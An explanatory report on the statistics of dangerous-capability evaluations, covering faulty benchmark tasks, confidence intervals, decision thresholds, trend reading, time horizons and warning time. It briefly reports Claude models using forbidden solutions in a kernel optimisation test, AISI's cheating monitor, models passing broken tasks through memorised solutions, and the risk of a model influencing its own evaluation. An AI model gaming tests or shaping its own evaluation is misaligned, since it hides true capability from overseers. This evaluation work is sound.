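If a share f of the tasks in a suite is impossible, the highest possible score is 1 − f. To score L on the whole suite, a model has to complete L / (1 − f) of the solvable tasks. With 20% impossible tasks, a 50% threshold requires 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, of the solvable ones. A model that can do 60% of the solvable tasks would score 48% and look safe. With 30% impossible tasks, the requirement rises to 71%, and if half the suite is impossible, only a model that completes every solvable task reaches the threshold.

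OpenAI published evidence in February 2026 that faults in the problems themselves caused many failures on SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six experienced software engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
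- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description never asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. Faulty problems are bound to be common in such a selection, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the total number of faulty problems could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

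The faults are a problem for Anthropic's 50% threshold, which uses the hard problems from this benchmark. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems it was given. If nine of those were impossible, it solved just over 50% of the 33 solvable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, or 47%, and would be over 50% of the solvable ones if three were impossible.

We don't know how many of OpenAI's faulty problems are in Anthropic's selection. Anthropic used only problems it considered valid, which may have removed some of them. But hard problems are the ones models often fail, so the two selections probably overlap. Faulty problems would lower the score and memorised answers would raise it, and the total doesn't show which effect is larger.

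In the same publication, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents then confirmed 200 of those as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

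Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, but the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memorised or copied solutions could all have contributed. Broken tasks therefore lower some scores and raise others, and an evaluator can't correct for them by dividing the total by 70%.

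### Checks that reveal the faults

The most general check is to read the *transcripts*, the records of what a model did at each step. They can show whether a model refused, submitted its work in the wrong format, ran out of tokens or found the answer key. Anthropic read transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had used forbidden solutions in a kernel optimisation test. Anthropic later used Claude to compare results across tests and found the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6.

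People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators increasingly use models to sort them. AISI revised its automated cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples that staff had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged a further risk of using models this way when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, its staff had relied heavily on the model to fix the evaluation software and analyse the results, so a model with bad aims could have influenced its own tests. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals.

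Human baselines, in which skilled people attempt the same tasks with the same tools, can expose missing software and impossible instructions. An expert who tried AISI's misconfigured cyber evaluation would probably have found the fault before a model did. Reviewing a task without attempting it is less reliable. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500, but many of those were still faulty.

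A *reference solution* is an answer that the task's designers know to be correct. If it fails the tests, the task or the grader is broken. If it passes, the task is possible, but the grader may still reject other correct answers. For example, the tests that required a particular function name would accept the reference solution because the name came from that solution. Running several solutions written by different people would catch this fault, and running deliberately incomplete ones would show whether the grader is too lenient.

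To detect memorised answers, evaluators can use *held-out tasks*, which they keep out of the developer's training data. If a model scores much higher on public tasks than on held-out tasks of equal difficulty, this suggests that the public tasks were in its training data. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public problems from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. It first stated that it had used only the public training problems, then corrected this to include the public test problems. Its results chart had originally shown scores on those test problems, which memorised answers could have inflated. Anthropic replaced these scores with ones from a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

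Evaluators can also compare a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on related harmless ones. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this guards against hidden ability better than searching transcripts does, because many skills are closely linked. If a model improves at ordinary biology but not at dangerous biology, evaluators should investigate why.

Claude Opus 4.6's results included a mismatch of this sort. It scored 60.3% on questions about creative but harmless biological engineering, compared with 52.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. But in a trial where experts wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, compared with 0.61 for those who used Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so we can't tell from the trial whether the lower score came from a less helpful model or a shorter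 deadline.

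## Estimating the error in a task-completion rate

Even on a suite with no false passes or failures, a task-completion rate depends partly on luck. A model that attempts the same tasks again will usually solve a slightly different number of them. An evaluator who had picked other tasks of the same kind would also have got a different score. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation between runs, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

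Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. Suppose an evaluator runs a model K times on each of n tasks, and p_i is its per-task success rate on task i. The variance of the score R, which is the square of its typical error, is then

Var(R) = [Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / n

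The first term in the brackets measures how much the success rate varies between tasks. The second measures how much results on the same task vary between runs. More runs (a larger K) shrink only the second term, while more tasks (a larger n) shrink both.

Which sources of error matter depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the test) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider range of similar questions). Variation between runs adds error to estimates of both, but the choice of questions adds error only to estimates of generalized accuracy. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

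### Two scores just under 50%

Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 hard SWE-bench problems, or 39.5%. A common approximation for the error treats each task as a single pass or failure:

R ± 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / n)

This gives a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For Claude Opus 4, the error is 14.8 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from about 25% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems (47.2%), 1.26 short of half, and its interval runs from about 33% to 62%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither score shows that the model would solve less than half of a larger set of such problems.

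The approximation tends to give intervals that are too wide for averaged scores, as Miller notes. It assumes that every task contributes either 0 or 1, but a task attempted ten times can contribute 0.3 or 0.7, and such fractional scores are less spread out than zeros and ones with the same average. The size of the excess depends on the results for individual tasks. If Claude Opus 4 always solved the same problems and never the others, the approximation would be about right. If it solved every problem in 39.5% of runs, the tasks wouldn't differ, and the error over ten runs would be only 4.7 points.

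That 4.7 points is also the largest error that variation between runs could cause on the fixed set of problems. If Anthropic's policy had set the threshold at half of these 42 problems, Claude Opus 4 would therefore be clearly below it, and the wide interval would be irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 2.8 points below 50%, so ten runs might not be enough to show even whether its average on the same 45 problems was under 50%.

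The wider interval matters because Anthropic uses the problems as a proxy for a wide range of engineering work. But the interval covers only the error from sampling problems like these, not the possibility that they are a poor proxy. Anthropic also chose the problems by estimated length, not at random, so the larger collection they are assumed to be sampled from is partly hypothetical.

### How much more runs can help

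In an example by Miller, a model's success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also reduce variation between runs. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can make results differ more from task to task.

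*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of extra runs by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average out. The researchers used a low temperature, so repetition may help more at the higher settings common in other tests.

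If Claude Opus 4 varied between runs as much as the median model studied, its ten runs would give an interval of about 27% to 53%. If it varied as much as the most variable model, even unlimited runs would give an interval of 28% to 51%, so Anthropic would have needed more problems to exclude 50%.

Ten attempts at the same problem provide much less information about other problems than attempts at ten different ones, so it is a mistake to count ten runs of 42 problems as 420 independent attempts. Doing so gives an interval of 35% to 44%, which seems to put Claude Opus 4 safely below the threshold. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

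### Small suites and zero scores

The standard formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals from *bootstrapping*, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the results, also did worse on smaller benchmarks.

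Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that worked well at every size. One is the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula for pass-or-fail results. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible success rates and updates it with the results. For Claude Opus 4, the Wilson interval is 26% to 55%, so the correction makes little difference with 42 problems.

The choice of formula matters a great deal for Anthropic's original suite of five tasks, where a model had to pass three to meet the 50% threshold. For a model that passes two, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −3% to 83%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval is 12% to 77%.

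A model would have to fail all five tasks for us to be 95% confident that it would pass less than half of such tasks. A model that would pass exactly half of them has a 19% chance of passing one or none of the five, but only a 3% chance of passing none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software tool that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Based on simulations, Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping for tests with fewer than 100 items.

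#### The rule of three

The standard formula fails completely when a model never succeeds, because it gives an error of zero. An upper bound has to come from the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

According to the *rule of three*, if a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*. Wang and colleagues use this rule to decide when a problem is effectively beyond a model. After no successes in 128 attempts, the bound is 3/128, or 2.3%.

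Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30% on its success rate, and the exact formula gives 26%, so a model that completes the attack one time in four could still fail ten times in a row. Bringing the bound below 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures, which is expensive when each attempt uses up to 100 million tokens. The bound also applies only to what the evaluator sampled, so even many failures at one task don't limit the success rate on a different one.

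### Tasks that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same source often aren't, because a model that can do one is more likely to do the others. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which widen the interval according to how closely results within each group agree. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

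If each source supplies m tasks, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar results from the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used the public results of 129 AI systems to measure how this affects the error in a score. The typical error was 7.1 points with 40 problems chosen at random, and 9.0 points with 20 problems from each of two projects. Those 40 problems from two projects therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones.

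The value of ρ was only about 0.037, but even a small correlation can widen the interval noticeably when each project supplies many problems. Suppose the 42 problems given to Claude Opus 4 came from three projects, 14 from each. The design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.037, or about 1.5, and the interval would widen from 25–54% to 22–58%. The real effect may be smaller, because Anthropic's problems were all hard and Qiu found that ρ fell to 0.012 after adjusting for difficulty. With that value, the interval would be about 24–55%.

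An evaluator with only a few sources can't easily measure ρ from the test itself. When Qiu tried to estimate the error by resampling whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Earlier results from ten other systems worked much better. They predicted how much the error would grow for a typical new system to within 3%, if the test used at least two projects.

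#### Hierarchical models

Groups of tasks can also help an evaluator estimate success rates from a small suite. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations that may have 20 or fewer data points. Its *hierarchical models* estimate the success rates of all categories together. Each estimate moves towards the overall rate, and moves furthest where there is little data.

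Claude Opus 4 solved neither of Anthropic's two medium reverse-engineering challenges, but solved 5 of the 15 medium challenges overall. Based on those two challenges alone, its estimated completion rate for medium reverse-engineering challenges is 0%. If a hierarchical model gave the overall rate as much weight as six extra challenges, the estimate would be (0 + 6 × 1/3) / (2 + 6), or 25%. In practice, the weight depends on how much completion rates differ between categories.

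The method requires more assumptions than a simple average. If a model is unusually good at one kind of attack and the suite has only two tasks of that kind, the model's weaker results elsewhere will pull the estimate down, which is a serious error in an evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability. NIST found that a related method gave similar scores to averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also notes that evaluators can check some of the extra assumptions against the data.

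### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract their scores task by task. Much of the luck of the task selection then cancels out, because a hard selection usually lowers both scores. With standard errors SE_A and SE_B for the two scores, and a correlation r between their results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

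Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the hard SWE-bench problems and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. With the conservative formula for each score, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 21 points if the evaluator ignores that both models attempted the same problems. If the evaluator accounts for this pairing, the margin falls to 15 points when the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, and to 9 points when the correlation is 0.8. Pairing makes the comparison much more precise, but the result still doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 is better at such problems in general.

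Evaluators need many tasks to confirm a small difference between two models. In an example where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and couldn't reliably separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, even with paired comparisons.

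*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the simpler rule of declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than necessary. If two independent scores have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, but a direct test of the difference is significant at 2.8. With paired results, even smaller differences can be significant.

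Pairing makes a comparison more precise when the threshold is based on improvement over another model, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold of a 25% gain over Claude 2.1 on biology questions. It can't do this for a fixed 50% line, since there is no second model.

### Deciding by the score or by its upper bound

Luettgau and colleagues criticise safety policies, including Anthropic's, for comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. They ask whether, if the threshold is 25%, a model that scores 24.9% is entirely harmless and one that scores 25.1% is risky. They want decision rules that account for uncertainty in the score.

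The simplest such rule is to clear a model only if the upper confidence bound on its true completion rate is below the line. With 42 tasks and a 50% line, a rule that uses the score alone clears any model that completes 20 or fewer tasks. The bound rule, at one-sided 95% confidence, clears only models that complete 15 or fewer (36%). The table gives the error rates of both rules, assuming independent tasks with one attempt each. A false alarm means failing to clear a model whose true rate is below 50%, and a missed crossing means clearing one whose true rate is 50% or more.

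| Model's true rate | Possible error | Score below 50% | Upper bound below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | False alarm | 0.5% | 16% |
| 40% | False alarm | 12% | 66% |
| 50% | Missed crossing | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | Missed crossing | 7% | 0.1% |

The score rule clears a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold almost half the time. The bound rule rarely makes that mistake, but it fails to clear two thirds of the models with a true rate of 40%. Which rule is better depends on the consequences of each error. If a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of extra testing, a developer can tolerate many of them to avoid missing a dangerous model. If a false alarm halts a release, the developer has a strong incentive to weaken the rule. False alarms also become more frequent when several suites each have their own threshold.

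Claude Opus 4 would have narrowly failed the bound rule. Its one-sided upper bound is about 52% by the conservative formula, and slightly over 50% if its runs varied as much as those of the median model in the programming study. The bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 59%, far above the threshold. Discussing that model's release, thezvi similarly argues that a developer has to rule out a dangerous capability and not merely judge it unlikely, a standard that a score just under the threshold would not meet.

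The bound rule works better with more tasks. For it to have an 80% chance of clearing a model, the suite needs roughly this many independent tasks:

| Model's true rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 45% | 620 |
| 47.2% | 2,000 |

Averaging many runs per task would reduce these task counts by about a quarter, if the median result from Zhou and colleagues applies. Evaluating a model with a true rate of 47.2%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, would still require about 1,500 tasks, three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

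With the task suites developers have, confidence bounds can't show which side of the 50% threshold a model is on when its true rate is close to it. They also leave a sharp cutoff, since an upper bound of 49.9% clears a model and one of 50.1% does not. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that the true rate is over 50%. If every true rate was equally likely before the test, and each task counts as one pass or failure, that probability is about 9% for Claude Opus 4 and a little over one in three for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could decide in advance which probabilities call for more testing and which call for stricter safeguards, so that a narrow miss and a clear one would lead to different responses.

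## Reading the rate as a trend

The 39.5% for Claude Opus 4 and the 47.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 are two of eight scores for models that Anthropic released between February 2025 and February 2026. A developer can try to use a series like this to estimate when a future model will reach the 50% threshold, and so how much time is left to prepare. The estimate is only good if the scores are comparable and a given rise in the rate always means about the same rise in ability, and neither condition is fully met here.

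### The hard SWE-bench problems, model by model

| Model | Date | Problems solved, on average | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 9.65 of 42 | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% |
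| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% |

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved fewer than a quarter of the problems. Three months later, Claude Opus 4 scored 16.5 percentage points higher. After that the gains shrank. The rate rose by 4.4 points in the six months between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the last four models scored within 1.3 problems of one another.

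The test changed partway through. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 problems and noted that it had previously used only 42, but it didn't say why it had added three. If the 45 include the original 42, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 17.4 and 20.4 of the original problems (41% to 49%), depending on how it did on the new ones. It may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 4.1 on the problems they shared.

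The change also raised the threshold from 21 problems to 22.5. If the two newest models never solved any of the three added problems, Claude Opus 4.6 would have solved 50.6% of the original 42 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.7%, both over the threshold. If they always solved all three, they would have solved 43% and 45% of the original set. Scores on the 42 shared problems would show whether either model passed the original threshold, but the system cards give only totals.

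The number of runs also varied. Anthropic ran the test 20 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although its rule specifies an average over ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 21.24 can't come from ten complete runs either, since the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. It would fit 25 runs, the number Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full benchmark. Extra runs make a score steadier without pushing it up or down, so this matters much less than the added problems.

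Other series have worse breaks. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4's best run on the simulated-robot task scored 1.25. In September, it reported a best score of 0.769 for the same model and 1.005 for Claude Opus 4.1. Comparing Opus 4's May score with Opus 4.1's September score suggests a decline, while the September scores alone show an improvement. Anthropic also reported different best speedups for Claude Opus 4 on the kernel optimisation test, 72.65 times in May and 48.92 times in September. A developer can avoid these breaks by rerunning older models whenever it changes the test and publishing the old and new results together.

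### Equal gains in ability, unequal gains in the rate

Even on a test that never changes, the rate doesn't rise in step with ability. A common way to describe the relationship is the *logistic model*, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is 2 units above the task's difficulty, and 12% of the time if its ability is 2 units below. The table shows the expected rate on two invented suites as ability rises in equal steps.

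| Ability | Equal thirds at difficulty 0, 2 and 4 | All tasks at difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 2% |
| 0 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 79% | 88% |
| 6 | 95% | 98% |

On the suite where every task is equally hard, the four steps add 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although ability rises by the same amount each time. The mixed suite has a gentler curve because some of its tasks are always near the limit of what the model can do.

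The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is more dangerous for a rule-out evaluation. A developer whose models score 2% and then 12% on the uniform suite might expect the next to score about 22%, but the same gain in ability would take it to 50%. At the top, a developer could wrongly conclude that progress had stopped when the model had few failed tasks left to improve on.

If all the tasks are about equally hard, an evaluator can undo the curve relating ability to completion rate by converting a rate p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the distance between the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty. On this scale, the increases from 2% to 12% and from 12% to 50% are both about 2 units.

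### Why the scores stalled just below 50%

The ordinary S-shape can't explain the stall in the hard SWE-bench scores. The curve is steepest around 50%, where the scores stalled, so steady progress in ability should have produced the largest gains there. After conversion, the score rises by 0.78 units from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, but by only 0.18 from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

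Other scores kept rising in the meantime. The general benchmark scores below come from a comparison that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the AI research scores come from each model's system card.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench problems | 45.3% | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| All of SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
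| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.0% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual reasoning puzzles) | 13.6% | 37.6% | 68.8% |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 29.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Speeding up language-model training | 5.5 times | 16.5 times | 34 times |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified as a whole also stalled, so the difficulty of the 45 problems is probably not the only cause. If no model could pass the 82 or so problems that OpenAI's audit found seriously faulty, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and Claude Opus 4.6 would be close to it.

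The hard subset could also have a ceiling of this kind, but it would have to be very low to explain slow gains. If nine of the 45 problems were impossible, Claude Opus 4.6 would have solved 59% of the other 36 and still had plenty of room to improve. If 20 were impossible, it would have solved 85% of the remaining 25, and we would expect slow gains. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the number of impossible problems is close to 20.

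The completion rate can stall even when no task is faulty, if the suite has a gap in difficulty. In a suite with half its tasks at difficulty −2 and half at difficulty 8, a model with an ability of 2 completes 49% of the tasks, and a model with an ability of 4 completes 51%. This difference in ability is as large as any step in the earlier table, but both models complete nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar split in their programming tests, where a model usually either passed a problem every time or failed it every time.

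Another possible explanation is that Claude stopped improving much at this kind of bug repair while it got better at other work. Results for individual problems would help distinguish these explanations. If every recent model fails the same 20 or so problems in every run, an engineer could read those problems to find out whether they are broken or just very hard. OpenAI's audit makes broken problems the best-supported explanation, though the size of their effect is a guess.

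The rate can stay below the threshold even when models may already have the ability the threshold stands for. In September 2025, when the rate was 45.3%, Anthropic wrote that its models could arguably already do the two-to-eight-hour tasks represented by the 50% threshold.

### Self-replication tasks

The success rate in AISI's self-replication tests is on the steep part of its curve. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute said that success on a set of precursor tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tasks test separate skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without human help.

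Suppose the rates were exactly 5% and 60%, the tasks were equally hard and ability rose steadily. The rate would have been about 22% after the first year. The second year would have added 38 points, more than twice the first year's gain, even though ability grew no faster. At the same pace, the rate would reach 89% after a third year and 98% after a fourth. A chart of the raw percentages would seem to show progress speeding up and then slowing down.

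AISI cautioned that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. One reason for caution is that a model must complete every step of a long task, so the success rates for the steps multiply. If replication took four stages with no second tries, a 5% success rate at each stage would give about a six-in-a-million chance of completing all four, and a 60% rate would give a 13% chance. The chance of complete success would then have grown by a factor of about 20,000, while the average success rate grew by a factor of 12.

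### Measures without a fixed ceiling

Any fixed suite eventually saturates. Researchers have built two measures that are supposed to keep rising as models improve.

#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses the logistic model, with the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of difficulty. METR runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

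success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how steeply the success rate falls each time the task length doubles, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the curve gives a success rate of 50%.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, meaning that its predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is 50%, and β is 0.6. Its predicted chance of success is then 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

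The unit is easier to interpret than a share of tasks. It also depends less directly on the mix of easy and hard tasks, because adding easy tasks to the curve fit mostly confirms what the evaluator already knew about short tasks.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon more than doubled, while the average number of hard SWE-bench problems solved rose by 0.24. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

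The newest values are also the least certain. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but fitting it requires tasks that a model often fails, and METR has few that are long enough for the strongest models. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that it couldn't measure reliably above that length with its current tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later was also very uncertain, partly because it depended on how METR counted cheating.

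The values also depend on choices in the fit. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the recent pace. AISI's cyber suite has the same shortage of long tasks as METR's.

This shortage will probably get worse. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic predicted that frontier models would soon solve all the short, well-defined tasks that human experts can. It expected models to remain weak at work that takes much longer and involves other people. Building a suite of tasks that each take weeks would be expensive, and timing people on them would cost even more.

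#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits S-curves to all the benchmarks together to find the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best reproduce the scores.

This works because some models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks, which lets Epoch place the benchmarks on one scale. For example, if an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, a model with an ability of 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 4 scores 98% and 50%, so the two models differ by only 10 points on the easy benchmark but by 38 on the hard one. As models saturate the easy benchmarks, Epoch can rely on harder ones instead.

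On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's September 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra is 167. Epoch estimates the recent trend at about 14 points a year, so Astra's score was close to the trend.

An ECI score of 167 doesn't correspond to anything a model can do, whereas a time horizon of eight hours at least describes a kind of work. A developer would have to find out separately which score goes with a dangerous ability. Scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic uses an internal version of the index, and the day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it changed the labels so that readers wouldn't confuse its figures with the public ones.

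A general index can also hide a jump in one field, so Epoch AI built a version from cyber tests alone. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend on that version, which a policymaker watching only the general index might have missed.

### Warning time

Anthropic's 2023 policy made the safety buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that testers would see a model cross the threshold before it became dangerous. The policy measured both in effective compute, but the same reasoning works in calendar time. Let L be the time between the moment models pass the score threshold and the moment they reach the worrying ability. If the developer tests at intervals of T and needs a further time A to run each test and analyse the results, the warning time is

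- L − A, if a test happens to start just as models pass the threshold
- L − T − A, if they pass it just after a test has started

To be sure of having time P to put safeguards in place, the developer needs L to be at least T + A + P.

L depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a developer worries about models that reach a time horizon of eight hours, so it sets its threshold at two hours, which leaves a buffer of two doublings. The table uses METR's two doubling times, 30 days for testing and analysis, and either six or three months between tests.

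| Doubling time | Days from threshold to danger | Worst-case warning, tests every six months | Worst-case warning, tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 392 | 179 days | 271 days |
| 89 days | 178 | 35 days too late | 57 days |

In the worst case, the same buffer and six-monthly schedule give about half a year of warning at the slower pace and none at the faster one. At the faster pace with a random starting point, the developer would still get the result in time in about 81% of cases.

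Test errors also reduce warning time. If weak elicitation halves the measured horizon, the alarm is delayed by one doubling time. At the faster pace that is 89 days, so the alarm comes 32 days too late instead of 57 days early. Sampling error can delay the alarm by a whole test interval, since a model that has just reached the threshold may score below it by chance and go unnoticed until the next scheduled test.

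Developers have set similar intervals for testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised tests every three months. The version in force in September 2025 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no measure of how much they added. In six months, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 1.9, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 4.2.

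In practice Anthropic has tested more often than that, because it kept releasing models. It ran a broad set of automated tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though it judged that the model didn't need a comprehensive assessment. No gap in the hard SWE-bench series is longer than about three months.

#### Crossings that came between two tests

The calculation assumes smooth progress, but a developer sees a jump with each new model. Anthropic's tests of AI research and engineering skills show how much warning those jumps left.

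| Test | Threshold | Last result below it | First result above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deduplication | 20% | 13% (Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025) | 33% (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4 times | 2.5 times (Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025) | 5.5 times (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) |
| Kernel optimisation, hard version | 100 times | 67 times (Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025) | 109 times (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) |
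| Second AI research suite | 0.6 | 0.514 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | 0.604 (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |

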